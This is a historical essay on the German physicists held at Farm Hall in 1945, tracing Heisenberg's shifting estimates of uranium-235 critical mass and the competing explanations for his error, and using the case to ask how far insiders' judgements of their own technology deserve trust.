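# Farm Hall's wrong estimates of critical mass, and how far to trust insiders' judgements of what their own field can do

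## Farm Hall and the question of what insiders know

Farm Hall is a country house near Cambridge, England, where the British held ten German scientists from 3 July 1945 to 3 January 1946 and secretly recorded their conversations. The Allies wanted to know how far Germany's wartime nuclear research had got. Historians have returned to the recordings mostly because of the evening of 6 August 1945, when the scientists learned that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Nine of the ten had worked on nuclear fission, and the group reacted with disbelief.

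German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* contains the British report on that evening. Shortly before dinner Major T. H. Rittner, the officer in charge, told the chemist Otto Hahn that the BBC had announced that an atomic bomb had been dropped. Hahn had discovered the process that made such a weapon possible, and he told Rittner that he felt responsible for the deaths. Rittner calmed him with a good deal of alcohol and they went down to dinner, where Hahn told the others. Werner Heisenberg, a founder of quantum mechanics and the most eminent physicist in the house, said, "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) prints an exchange from the same evening in which he asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium". It had not, and he suggested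 that "some dilettante in America" was bluffing. He also said a bomb would need tons of uranium, though he had once told Hahn tens of kilograms. Their doubt ended when they all listened to the official bulletin at nine o'clock.

Before the bulletin, while he still doubted the news, Heisenberg distinguished discoveries, which can surprise anybody, from inventions, where surprises "can really only occur for people who" have had nothing to do with them. He found the present case "a bit odd" after five years of work. He seems to have meant this as a reason for doubt, since men who had spent the war on the same problem would have known if a bomb were so near. Within hours he had to accept that the bomb existed.

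If Heisenberg's rule were sound, anyone who wanted to know about a new technology could ask the people building it and believe them. His own case shows that the rule can fail, but it is harder to say when it fails and in which direction. This is hardest in a field that moves fast, where much of the relevant knowledge is secret and what an expert learned a few years ago may no longer hold. Artificial intelligence is now the clearest example. The people who know most about the newest systems are largely those who build them, and everyone else has to decide how far to trust what they say.

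### The physics in outline

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the split releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each round of splitting sets off the next, the result is a chain reaction. In a 1942 lecture to German officials, Heisenberg compared the neutrons to a population, which dies out unless births keep up with deaths. A small lump of uranium loses too many neutrons through its surface to keep the reaction going. The critical mass is the smallest amount of a fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which tends to absorb neutrons without splitting. The useful part is a rare variant, or isotope, called uranium-235. Extracting it, which is called isotope separation, is laborious because the two isotopes are chemically alike, and the German group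 thought it impracticable in wartime. A reactor, which the scientists called an "engine" or "machine", releases energy gradually and can run on natural uranium. It also produces plutonium, another material for bombs.

### The ten men and the German project

The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), and Bernstein and Cassidy describe what each man had done during the war.

| Internee | Wartime work on fission |
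|---|---|
| Erich Bagge | Isotope separation |
| Kurt Diebner | Official of Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office; chief administrator of the early project |
| Walther Gerlach | Chief administrator from about the end of 1943 |
| Otto Hahn | Continued to study the products and consequences of fission |
| Paul Harteck | Isotope separation, and production of heavy water, a rare form of water used in reactors |
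| Werner Heisenberg | Theory of fission and of reactors |
| Horst Korsching | Isotope separation |
| Max von Laue | None |
| Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker | Nuclear theory, with Heisenberg |
| Karl Wirtz | Design of reactor experiments, under Heisenberg |

The scientists detained at Farm Hall were not a panel of bomb experts. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, apparently saw the detention as a way to keep German scientists out of Soviet and French hands. Bernstein and Cassidy add that the Allies took Hahn and von Laue partly so that these two senior men would influence the rebuilding of German science. Others who had mattered to the German project, such as the physicist Walther Bothe, were never at Farm Hall.

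Germany started nuclear research early. Hahn and his colleague Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission in Berlin in December 1938. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 1939 the Reich Research Council and Army Ordnance had each convened physicists to consider its uses. When war broke out in September, the army took control of all nuclear research, nearly three years before the Americans set up the equivalent body. Heisenberg joined the project within weeks. Its members called themselves the Uranium Club and worked at several sites, including Leipzig, Berlin and an army proving ground south of Berlin.

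Gottstein, a physicist who worked under Heisenberg after the war, defends him in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (2016). Gottstein writes that by 1941 Heisenberg had concluded that a bomb was feasible in principle, through isotope separation or plutonium, but that either route would take many years and was beyond Germany's wartime means. In *Selling Uranium* (2024), Walker agrees about the official verdict: a review in the winter of 1941–42 found that Germany could not make atomic bombs in time to affect the war, and the project passed from Army Ordnance to the Reich Research Council, which handled civilian research.

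The scientists now risked losing their exemptions from service at the front, and in Walker's account they began to "sell" their work. They did not promise a bomb, but they emphasized how powerful one would be. On 26 February 1942 Heisenberg, in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, told senior officials that pure uranium-235 would be an explosive of "unimaginable force", though very hard to obtain. In June the researchers told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years with the resources at hand.

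Any prospect of an industrial effort to make a bomb lapsed at that point, but German History in Documents and Images overstates the change when it describes the project as "scrapped". Speer backed the reactor, generously in Walker's judgement, and the experiments went on until April 1945, when the last one, in the southwestern village of Haigerloch, fell short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The project was small. When Heisenberg remarked at Farm Hall that the Americans seemed to have put 180,000 people on the bomb, Harteck replied that this was a hundred times what Germany had.

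French troops swept through the area at the end of April. Within hours the Alsos mission, an Allied intelligence unit that searched for German nuclear research, had stopped the work and seized many of the scientists and their papers. By 8 May, as David Cassidy recounts in his introduction to the 1942 lecture, Alsos had confirmed that no German bomb existed and had chosen ten men for longer detention. They spent some weeks in France and Belgium before the British flew them to England.

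### What survives of the recordings

R. V. Jones, a leading figure in British scientific intelligence, had microphones hidden in the rooms before the guests arrived. A bilingual team listened to everything but recorded only the talk that seemed useful, on shellac-coated metal discs. The team transcribed and translated only the recorded conversations of special intelligence value. Every week or two, Rittner summarised and excerpted the English text in a report, and copy number one went to Groves. The team then reused the discs, so the German originals no longer exist, as Gottstein notes.

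Heisenberg recalled at Farm Hall that in spring 1942 he and others had given the education minister "absolutely definite proof that it could be done". Cassidy thinks "it" most likely means making a bomb. But Harteck replied by talking about the price of heavy water, which suggests a reactor. Nobody can check the German to see what "it" referred to, which matters for any argument that depends on that one word.

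The physicist Amand Lucas, writing in Europhysics News in 2007, calls the transcripts "totally trustworthy" because the speakers did not know that anyone was listening. His reasoning holds better for the bedrooms than for the dinner table, where Rittner was present and Heisenberg made his remark about inventions. Gerlach warned that same night that the group could discuss some things among themselves but not "in front of an Englishman", including that they had not tried hard enough.

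Groves disclosed in his 1962 memoirs that the reports existed, but the British government kept them closed for another thirty years. Gottstein dates their release to 1991 and Lucas to 1992. The later date is almost certainly right, because the defence minister Archie Hamilton told the British Parliament that officials had withheld the documents on grounds of national security, reviewed them in 1992 and only then judged that they could be released (Hansard, 1993). A complete edition was published in 1993, and the file is now free to download as The National Archives' *Operation EPSILON (detention of German nuclear scientists)* (1945).

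### Insiders and their estimates

An insider is someone who works on the technology in question and has access to unpublished knowledge of it. By that definition, nine of the ten were insiders to fission research. Von Laue was not, although most of his colleagues at his institute took part. But none of the ten was an insider to the Manhattan Project. Heisenberg's rule about inventions does not distinguish between the German attempt to use fission, which he had a great deal to do with, and the American one, which he had nothing to do with.

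Insiders also disagree. In the small hours Bagge and von Weizsäcker argued about what the physicists had advised in September 1939. Von Weizsäcker remembered even the scientists saying that it could not be done, while Bagge remembered everyone saying that it must be done at once. Harteck estimated that nine in ten had not understood the matter and had spoken against it, and that a third of those who did understand had also been against it.

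A capability estimate is a judgement of what a technology can do now, or could do by a given date with given means. In 1942 the researchers told Speer that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources at hand, an estimate that specifies the capability, the date and the means. Hahn said at dinner that he had not thought a bomb possible for another twenty years. His remark gives a date but no means, so it is harder to count as an error by him or anyone else.

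Much of the talk that night is hard to follow because the speakers slid between three questions. The first is whether something is possible at all. The group had little doubt about this, and Harteck said they had known that a bomb could be made in principle. The second is whether the group could do it with its own money, people and factories. Heisenberg said, "I never thought that we would make a bomb," and Harteck observed that they could never have employed 56,000 workmen. The third is whether anyone could do it by a given date. About a year earlier, a Foreign Office contact had asked Heisenberg whether the Americans might soon drop a uranium bomb on Dresden. He had answered "No" with complete conviction, and for 1944 he was right.

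Von Weizsäcker said they had all been convinced the thing "could not be completed during this war", but he did not say by whom. If he meant by Germany, he was judging resources these men knew at first hand, but if he meant by any country, he was also judging laboratories they had never seen and methods they had not thought of. The physics of fission was the same everywhere, so an insider's knowledge is most useful for judging whether something is possible. It still helps him judge what his own group can do, but it may be of rather little use for judging what a rival can do by next summer, unless he knows what the rival has. Even if he is right that his own group cannot do it, another group might. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible and that somebody could build one by August 1945, but not whether Germany could have done so, and the internees argued about that for half the night.

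Two more terms help in assessing insiders' judgements. Calibration is how well someone's stated confidence in their claims matches how often those claims prove true. Directional bias is a tendency to err repeatedly on the same side rather than on both. Suppose an engineer makes ten predictions about the coming year, each with 80 percent confidence. She predicts five times that a machine will manage some task, and five times that a machine will fail at one. If about eight of the ten predictions come true, she is well calibrated. If only five do, she is overconfident, and her five misses may also show a directional bias. If she had predicted failure in three of the misses and success in the other two, her errors are scattered. If she had predicted failure in all five, she underestimates the machines, and someone who relies on her could sensibly adjust for it.

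Heisenberg erred in both directions. At dinner he underestimated what was possible. In 1947, however, he wrote in *Nature* that the material for his last reactor had been "just insufficient", and that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough. Park and colleagues examined surviving uranium from the project, reconstructed the experiment from wartime records and found that the reactor had been much further from working than he claimed. He made that claim after the war, with a reputation to mend, so it may not show what he believed in 1945, but it is still an insider's overestimate of his own reactor.

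## The figures Heisenberg gave for the bomb, 1942 to 1945

Heisenberg's claim about his last reactor appears in his own published writing, but for his bomb figures historians have to rely on an unsigned report, a letter, other men's memories and the Farm Hall reports. Gottstein collects the wartime figures, which all imply a critical mass in kilograms. Bernstein and Cassidy print the figures from the evening of 6 August 1945, which are mostly in tons. The true critical mass of uranium-235 is tens of kilograms.

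| When | Amount | Record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 or about 1942 | A few kilograms | Memoirs of the physicist Manfred von Ardenne | Postwar memory; accounts differ on who told him, and when |
| February 1942 | 10 to 100 kilograms | Army Ordnance report | Anonymous; may refer to plutonium |
| June 1942 | "The size of a pineapple" | Heisenberg's letter of 1948 | His own account, six years later; a size and not a weight |
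| During the war, no exact date | 50 kilograms | Hahn, at Farm Hall | Hahn's memory of what Heisenberg used to tell him |
| 6 August 1945, before the nine o'clock bulletin | 10 tons | Farm Hall reports | An amount he doubted the Americans had, not a stated requirement |
| The same conversation | 2 tons | Farm Hall reports | Hahn's summary of Heisenberg's view |
| The same conversation | 50, 500 or 5,000 kilograms | Farm Hall reports | A range so wide that it settles nothing |
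| 6 August 1945, late evening | About a ton | Farm Hall reports | A quick sum, with errors |
| 14 August 1945 | Roughly the true amount | Farm Hall reports | Came after he knew that the bomb had worked |

Two tons is 40 times the 50 kilograms that Hahn remembered, and ten tons is 200 times. A difference of that size determines whether a bomb is worth attempting. Thomas Powers, whose book portrays Heisenberg as having denied Hitler the bomb, discussed this in a 2001 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books. He wrote that if a bomb had needed tons, no country could have built one at the time, including the United States.

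### The wartime figures

Only the range of 10 to 100 kilograms comes from a wartime document, a report that Army Ordnance prepared for its review of the project in February 1942. Nobody knows for certain who wrote it. Leo Sartori, in a review of two books for the American Physical Society (1999), notes that Walker attributes it to Heisenberg. Gottstein treats Heisenberg's authorship as an assumption. Landsman (2002), in *Getting even with Heisenberg*, calls the range a rough estimate of unknown origin and adds that the report was in effect a proposal for a large research programme, most of which never took place. A small estimate of the material needed would have helped such a proposal, which is a reason for some caution about the range.

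The wording is only "10-100 kg of material", so the range may not refer to uranium. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose, a severe critic of Heisenberg, argued that the material was plutonium. Landsman thinks this is probable, though the context is too ambiguous for certainty. Even if Rose is right, the range still conflicts with Farm Hall, because the critical masses of plutonium and uranium-235 differ by far too little to explain a change from kilograms to tons.

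At the meeting with Speer in Berlin in June 1942, Field Marshal Erhard Milch of the air force asked how large a bomb would have to be to destroy a big city. Powers quotes an October 1948 letter to Samuel Goudsmit in which Heisenberg recalled answering that the "essentially active part" would be about the size of a pineapple. Goudsmit, the scientific head of Alsos, had publicly accused the German physicists of failing to understand the bomb, so Heisenberg had a strong reason to remember giving a good answer. Bagge, who was also at the meeting, gave his account some support by telling several interviewers, including Powers, that Heisenberg had shaped his hands in the air around something the size of a football.

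Heisenberg probably did describe something small, but it is less clear what he was describing. Milch had asked about destructive power, not critical mass. Jeremy Bernstein, writing in the same exchange as Powers, finds it "totally unclear" what Heisenberg had in mind, since at Farm Hall he seemed to have no clear idea how much of the uranium in a bomb would split. Gottstein thinks the pineapple comparison was not far from the truth, provided that it referred only to the uranium-235.

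Ardenne, an inventor who ran a private laboratory in Berlin, remembered a figure of a few kilograms. According to Gottstein, Ardenne wrote in his memoirs that Heisenberg had told him this around 1942. Powers, who cites the same memoirs and interviewed Ardenne in 1989, reports instead that Hahn gave Ardenne the figure in 1940 and named Heisenberg as his source. If Powers is right, Ardenne's figure and the 50 kilograms mentioned at Farm Hall both come through Hahn and should not count as independent evidence. The two figures also differ by a factor of roughly ten.

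These records are all weak, and any of them could be wrong in its details. But they all point the same way, and they come from people with different interests in the matter, so it seems fair to conclude that Heisenberg at least sometimes spoke of the quantity in kilograms during the war. None of the records shows how he arrived at that quantity.

### The exchange with Hahn

The figures of 6 August rest on better evidence, because other people wrote them down at the time. The listeners were chiefly interested in what the Germans knew about building a bomb, so they took down this part of the conversation with some care. Numbers are also easier to translate accurately than a phrase like "it could be done". But Ryan Dahn points out in *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) that the transcripts lose tone of voice and that the two surviving copies, one British and one American,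 differ slightly. The loss of tone matters more here, because some of Heisenberg's answers could be read as sincere, irritable or evasive.

Heisenberg first accepted that the Americans might have about ten tons of enriched uranium, meaning uranium with more than the natural share of uranium-235, but he could not believe they had ten tons of pure uranium-235. He did not quite say that a bomb needed ten tons, but his objection makes little sense unless he thought it needed roughly that much.

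Hahn said he had thought that very little uranium-235 was enough. Heisenberg replied that slightly enriched uranium would run a reactor but would not explode. This was true, but Hahn was asking about the pure isotope, so he asked directly whether the Americans could make a bomb with 30 kilograms of pure 235. Heisenberg said it "still wouldn't go off" because the neutrons travelled too far between collisions. This answer alone does not show that he was confused, since someone who thought a bomb needed 50 kilograms would also have said that 30 was not enough.

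Hahn then asked Heisenberg why he had always told him that a bomb took 50 kilograms but now said two tons. Heisenberg disputed neither number. In the conversation as Bernstein and Cassidy print it, the two-ton figure appears only in Hahn's question.

"I wouldn't like to commit myself for the moment," Heisenberg answered, and he repeated that the neutrons travelled a long way. If the Americans had used uranium-235, he said, the group ought to be able to work the matter out properly. It depended on whether the bomb had taken "50, 500 or 5000 kilograms", and they did not know the order of magnitude. This admission was the most accurate thing he said about the quantity all evening. If 50 kilograms might be enough, he could no longer reject the announcement on the grounds that the Americans could not have ten tons of uranium.

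Heisenberg did not draw that conclusion, but turned to isotope separation and said that the Americans might have some method unknown to the group. Hahn had just caught Heisenberg changing his figure by a factor of 40, but a few remarks later Hahn proposed that they bet on Heisenberg's suggestion that the announcement was a bluff.

Hahn and Heisenberg returned to the subject late that night, when they were alone and the bulletin had ended all doubt. Heisenberg now supposed that the Americans had built about a hundred thousand isotope-separation machines, which he reckoned would yield about 30 kilograms of uranium-235 a year. Hahn asked whether they would need that much. "I think so certainly," Heisenberg said, "but quite honestly I have never worked it out". He explained that he had never believed anyone could get pure uranium-235.

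This admission deserves more trust than most of what Heisenberg said about the bomb in later years, because he made it privately to an old colleague, it reflected badly on him, and neither man knew about the microphones. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to suppose that he had a deeper understanding and was hiding it from Hahn. But his reason for not calculating how much uranium-235 a bomb needed was partly circular. He dismissed separation as too difficult before he had worked out the quantity, even though the difficulty depended on it.

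Hahn then asked how the bomb exploded. Heisenberg explained, and finished with a quick calculation that gave about a ton of uranium. This conflicts with the rate of 30 kilograms a year he had given a few minutes earlier, at which the Americans would have needed more than thirty years to collect a ton. Neither man remarks on this in the printed conversation. After the bulletin, Heisenberg knew for certain that the weapon existed and that an aircraft had carried it, but his estimate was still above the right order of magnitude, at 20 times the amount Hahn remembered.

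Bernstein and Cassidy credit Heisenberg with clearly understanding the difference between a bomb and a reactor, but they are harsh about his calculation. In their view, he worked out how large a lump would have to be to hold a long chain of fissions from beginning to end, which is not what determines the critical mass. They doubt that he knew that evening how to define a critical mass. He also made an arithmetical slip, so his figure of a ton does not follow even from his own premises. Powers had defended the method as a kind of shorthand, but Bernstein replied in The New York Review of Books that it was "an entirely incorrect way" of estimating the quantity.

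### Worked estimates, recalled figures and guesses

How far each of the nine entries in the table can be trusted depends partly on how its author arrived at it. A worked estimate, meaning one that its author has derived or tested, can still be wrong. The figure that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls derived in Britain in 1940 was too low. But other people can check the steps and find the mistake, as Bernstein and Cassidy did with Heisenberg's estimate of a ton. Nobody can check the pineapple estimate this way, because no working for it survives and perhaps none existed.

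A recalled figure is at best as reliable as the basis for the original number, and it may also have been misremembered. Hahn's 50 kilograms is a recalled figure, from a chemist remembering what a physicist had told him. A guess rests only on a general sense of the subject. Heisenberg was open about the fact that "50, 500 or 5000 kilograms" was a guess.

The estimate of a ton is harder to classify. Heisenberg derived it in the middle of a conversation and did not check it, and he may also have been remembering an old result. In his APS review, Sartori says the calculation sounded to him like one Heisenberg had done before, and argues that Heisenberg would have remembered a much smaller answer if he had ever calculated one. Rose went further, as Lucas recounts in Europhysics News, and argued that Heisenberg had made the same error in 1940 and that the other German scientists had accepted the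 result uncritically because of who he was. On Rose's account, Heisenberg's statement "I have never worked it out" would mean only that he had never worked it out properly.

Charles Frank, who advised R. V. Jones on bomb questions during the war, gave some support for the earlier date in a later letter to Jones about a lecture Heisenberg gave at Farm Hall. Frank remembered that Heisenberg had opened the lecture with the faulty sum, as the way "they had worked it out before", and thought Heisenberg had said it was the estimate he gave at a conference in 1940. But Frank was writing to correct Jones, who had recalled the result of the sum as about 40 tons, whereas Frank recalled five. Frank also placed the lecture on the day after the news of Hiroshima, about a week too early. His letter is some evidence for a wartime figure in tons, but it is no better than the evidence of Ardenne's memoirs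 for a figure in kilograms.

A ton-scale figure would have been excusable in 1940. Landsman points out that confusion was general after the discovery of fission, and that even the first estimates by Enrico Fermi, who later built the first working reactor, were wrong by orders of magnitude. But Heisenberg was still giving a ton-scale figure in 1945.

It also matters whether a number is a best estimate, which its author thinks is the most likely value, or an upper limit, which its author is confident the true value does not exceed. The two can be far apart without contradicting each other. Heisenberg could sensibly have told Hahn that a bomb probably took 50 kilograms and certainly no more than a few tons. His reasoning was suited only to finding an upper limit, because a lump that could hold the whole chain of fissions would surely be large enough, but a far smaller one might also work. He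 nevertheless presented the result as the amount a bomb would need.

To show at dinner that the Americans could not have had enough uranium-235, Heisenberg needed a lower limit, an amount below which no bomb could work. Even a sound upper limit would not have helped him. His only argument for a lower limit was his remark about how far the neutrons travelled. The anonymous Army Ordnance report is more useful here because its range of 10 to 100 kilograms gives both limits, and the true figure lies between them.

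### The lecture of 14 August

The internees had arranged a series of colloquia, and on 14 August, eight days after the news, Heisenberg used one to explain the bomb to his colleagues. The record of this lecture is unusually good because it is one of the few passages for which the British kept the German as well as the translation.

This time he took the right approach, comparing the neutrons a lump produces with those it loses. His critics and his defenders agree about the result. Bernstein writes that he got "more or less the correct answer", Landsman that he first reached a realistic value at Farm Hall, and Gottstein that he presented a correct theory. This is the first figure in the series that clearly counts as a worked estimate by the definition above and is also roughly right.

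When Heisenberg gave his lecture on 14 August 1945, he had advantages that he had lacked during the war. He knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible and could be small enough to carry in an aeroplane, though not how to make one. He had also had a week with few other duties. The lecture therefore does not prove that he would have reached the same answer in 1940 or 1942 if asked.

The lecture does show that Heisenberg needed no new experiments and no secret American data to work out the critical mass. He already knew much of the theory. Frank took the lecture to be a polished version of mathematics that Heisenberg must have known from his reactor work. In *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, McCauley (2024) returns to an early paper in which Heisenberg calculated the critical size of a spherical reactor, and argues that participants in the controversy have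 not understood it adequately. Gottstein describes a study by Carl Meyer and Günter Schwarz, who followed Heisenberg's calculations of 1939 and 1940 in detail and found that he had stopped without calculating a figure for the critical mass, although he could have taken that last step.

Hans Bethe, who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos, concluded from this that Heisenberg did not know in 1945 how to calculate the critical mass and so could not have been working on a bomb (Bethe, 2000, in *The German Uranium Project*). The biographical article *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* quotes Bethe's judgement that Heisenberg "could have derived the information if he had tried". The lecture is direct evidence that Heisenberg could do the calculation. The case that he had never done it before is strong but less certain. It rests on his own admission to Hahn, the muddle of 6 August and the absence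 of any wartime derivation.

Walker, the main dissenter, attributes Heisenberg's performance on 6 August to a "temporary confusion", which would mean that Heisenberg had understood the matter during the war, became confused that evening and recovered within days. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, reject this. They note that Heisenberg's wartime description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and call it "vague and imprecise". In their view, neither he nor anyone else in Germany ever set out a realistic concept of a bomb, although the German physicists were more than capable of doing so.

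Heisenberg's wartime figures in kilograms give Walker only weak support. Someone who had never understood the problem would be unlikely to get it roughly right several times, but no working survives to show how Heisenberg reached the figures. Landsman, who finds the clash between these figures and Farm Hall puzzling, thinks the Germans may have hit on about the right value by chance, without being close to the reasoning that leads to it. If so, the 50 kilograms was never a worked estimate, and Heisenberg had no derivation to defend it with when Hahn reminded him of it at dinner.

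## Competing explanations of Heisenberg's error

Historians have to explain both why Heisenberg, after more than five years on the uranium project, had no worked estimate of the critical mass, and why he spoke of tons on 6 August 1945 when he had earlier spoken of kilograms. Some explanations address only one of these questions, so more than one may be true.

### Incompetence

Samuel Goudsmit gave the harshest explanation in *Alsos*, his 1947 book about the mission. He blamed the German failure on the scientists' gross incompetence and claimed that Heisenberg did not know the difference between a bomb and a reactor. Goudsmit had interrogated Heisenberg and had seen the Farm Hall reports, which he was not free to cite. He also had a personal grievance. The Nazis had killed his parents at Auschwitz, and according to Books & Culture, he had asked Heisenberg to intervene for them and never forgave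 what he saw as a feeble attempt.

Rudolf Peierls, who had been Heisenberg's student before he worked on the British bomb project, reported in The New York Review of Books in 1993 that Goudsmit later withdrew the claim about bombs and reactors but went on believing that Heisenberg had done his best to develop a bomb. In 1977 Goudsmit wrote to Peierls that he had had time to think, and that what physicists resented was that "this great physicist, our idol, wasn't any better than we are". Todorov, in *Werner Heisenberg*, adds that Goudsmit expressed regret for what he had written, both publicly and to Heisenberg's son.

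In a 1998 book, Paul Lawrence Rose revived the charge that Heisenberg had been wrong about the critical mass since 1940. In a letter to *Nature* the following year, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, Rose wrote that the Farm Hall reports had "fully demonstrated" the error. He also accused Walker of suppressing an explanation of the error that Charles Frank had given Walker in a taped interview in 1985.

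The best evidence for Rose's view is the faulty calculation Heisenberg did for Hahn on the night of 6 August. The Army Ordnance report of February 1942 also supports it. As Popp and colleagues read it, the only work on explosives the report cites is early work by Heisenberg and a younger physicist, Paul Müller, on an exploding reactor. Rose concluded that the Germans had pictured a bomb as an out-of-control reactor.

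But Rose has to show that Heisenberg was already making the mistake of 1945 in 1940, and his proof depends on a report that Heisenberg wrote for Army Ordnance in the first winter of the war. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, concluded that Rose had misread one of the report's central quantities. They also point out that Heisenberg wrote in the report that only almost pure uranium-235 would explode, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he thought a bomb was a runaway reactor. Heisenberg eventually solved the problem in little more than a week, so he did not lack the ability to solve it before, and they find it odd that he could have failed to grasp it for the whole war, as Rose claims.

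Recent work on Heisenberg's papers supports this view. McCauley (American Journal of Physics, 2024) concludes that the formula in the Farm Hall lecture was identical to one that Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939 and recalled from memory. The formula applied equally to a bomb, but in 1939 Heisenberg had misinterpreted his result. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) adds that he apparently made no bomb calculation before the lecture. It compares his work with other early estimates of critical size and finds fault with several of them. Peierls, for example, tried in 1939 to improve on a French physicist's method and did worse. If able people on both sides made such mistakes, one wrong calculation is weak evidence about Heisenberg's competence.

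Bernstein and Cassidy hold a milder version of this view. They accept that the group knew a few general principles, including the possibility of using plutonium, but find that the Germans had not seriously investigated any of the details and had left all the "really hard problems" alone. On this reading, Heisenberg failed to understand the bomb because he had not studied it, which is a criticism of how he spent his time more than of his ability.

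### Neglect

Peierls gives the same reason for the missing calculation that Heisenberg gave Hahn: pure uranium-235 seemed out of reach. He says the belief was natural because physicists before the war had separated isotopes only of light elements, which is easier, and had obtained only milligrams. Making enough for a bomb would have meant scaling the process up a million times. That looked utopian, so the amount of uranium-235 a bomb needed remained an academic question. Peierls says most scientists who might have considered it would have guessed tons. The pessimism passed in Britain and America but persisted in Germany, where "nobody, not even Heisenberg, made a serious effort" to find the answer.

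Peierls also thought the vagueness was in character, since Heisenberg was always casual about numbers. When Peierls became his student in the late 1920s, Heisenberg first asked him to check whether a recent experimental result could be an example of the uncertainty principle. A rough estimate would have shown that the effect was a hundred or even a thousand times too large. In a lecture translated from Russian in *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (Shifman, 2020), Peierls recalled that Heisenberg liked to guess the solution to a problem and then choose the mathematics that would produce it. He called this a good method for someone with Heisenberg's intuition but somewhat dangerous for anybody else.

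The British estimate of 1940 began with the same assumption. Shifman recounts, in dialogue that is obviously reconstructed, that in February of that year Peierls showed Otto Frisch an unpublished paper on the critical mass and asked whether it was safe to print. Frisch saw no harm in it, because a bomb would take tons of uranium and even then would not work. A few days later he asked what would happen if they considered only uranium-235. Within days they had a figure so small that it shocked them, though it was in fact too low. They still expected isotope separation to be enormously expensive, and supposed that a plant might cost as much as a battleship, but they now thought it worth the price. Heisenberg had decided that the quantity was out of reach before he worked it out, whereas Frisch and Peierls worked it out first.

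Even people inclined to think well of Heisenberg accept that he never did the calculation. Thomas Powers's sympathetic book inspired Michael Frayn's play *Copenhagen*, about Heisenberg's wartime visit to the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, but Frayn decided in his postscript that this conclusion was "inescapable", according to Partisan Review (2003).

But the reason Heisenberg gave Hahn cannot be complete, because it does not cover plutonium, which chemists can extract from reactor fuel without separating isotopes. In a February 1942 lecture quoted in Europhysics News, Heisenberg told officials that this new explosive would be much easier to obtain than uranium-235. That might have led someone in the project to ask how much of it a bomb would need, but Popp and colleagues find that nobody did. The Army Ordnance report praises plutonium in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical section,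 which draws on 140 secret reports, shows that nobody had pursued it. The Germans had no working reactor to make plutonium in, but Frisch and Peierls had estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 without having any.

Popp and colleagues attribute the gap partly to what the army had asked for. Heisenberg's task was to devise a source of heat, and no official ever required him or anyone else to work out how a bomb would function. Karl Becker, the trained chemist who had brought the project under Army Ordnance, killed himself in April 1940, and his successor was a career soldier with no ties to science. But Frisch and Peierls had no official mandate either, and they did their work out of curiosity. Popp and colleagues write that "we will never know" why no German physicist was curious enough to do the same.

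Popp and colleagues disagree on this point with Walker, who holds that whether the Germans tried to make a bomb depends on what "try" means. In his view, they did try if it means working as hard as they could with the materials they had. For the critical mass, at least, Popp and colleagues have the better case. Two people in Birmingham made a first estimate in a few days, so a shortage of materials cannot explain why Germany had none.

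Neglect explains Heisenberg's estimate of tons as well as the missing calculation. If most physicists had guessed before the war that the critical mass was in tons, someone who had never replaced that guess with a worked estimate could easily fall back on it. Neglect does not explain why Heisenberg had mentioned kilograms between then and Farm Hall.

### The Lesart

After the war several of the internees gave another reason for having no bomb: they had not wanted one. Max von Laue called this account the *Lesart*, German for "version" or "reading". He described its origin in an April 1959 letter to the publisher Paul Rosbaud, which Bernstein and Cassidy print. He wrote that some time after Heisenberg's lecture, the group developed a version at the table in which the German physicists had not really wanted the bomb, either because they could not have had it before the war ended or because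 they did not want it at all. Von Weizsäcker led these discussions and Heisenberg was mostly silent. "I did not hear the mention of any ethical point of view," von Laue added.

Von Laue was a good witness, since he was in the room and had no fission research of his own to defend, but he was writing almost fourteen years later. The Farm Hall reports broadly support him, though they suggest the version took shape sooner than he remembered. As early as 6 August, von Weizsäcker said they had not made a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn answered that he did not believe it. Bagge later called the claim "absurd" and said it might be true of von Weizsäcker but not of all of them.

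The next morning von Weizsäcker told von Laue that history would record a peaceful engine made in Germany and a "ghastly weapon of war" made by the Americans and the English. Gottstein defends this by saying that von Weizsäcker was stating a paradox and did not yet know that the Americans had built reactors too. Gottstein may be right, but von Weizsäcker had just been talking about how long it would take the scientists to clear themselves in the eyes of their countrymen.

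On 8 August the internees agreed on a joint memorandum, which von Laue signed with reservations. In it they made the modest claim that a bomb had not appeared feasible with the technical means available in Germany. Heisenberg claimed more in a 1947 article, writing that German physicists had "consciously striven to keep control of the project" and to direct it towards a reactor. In 1956 the journalist Robert Jungk, who had interviewed Heisenberg and von Weizsäcker, published a bestseller in which the Germans conspired to keep the bomb from Hitler. According to Ryan Dahn in Physics Today, Jungk admitted late in life that the book was an example of "wishful thinking in history".

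Bagge and Diebner printed a doctored version of Bagge's diary from Farm Hall. In the original, Bagge complained that some of Germany's best physicists had not "lift[ed] a finger" to support isotope separation. In the edited version, the Germans had known that a bomb was possible but had never seriously thought of building one.

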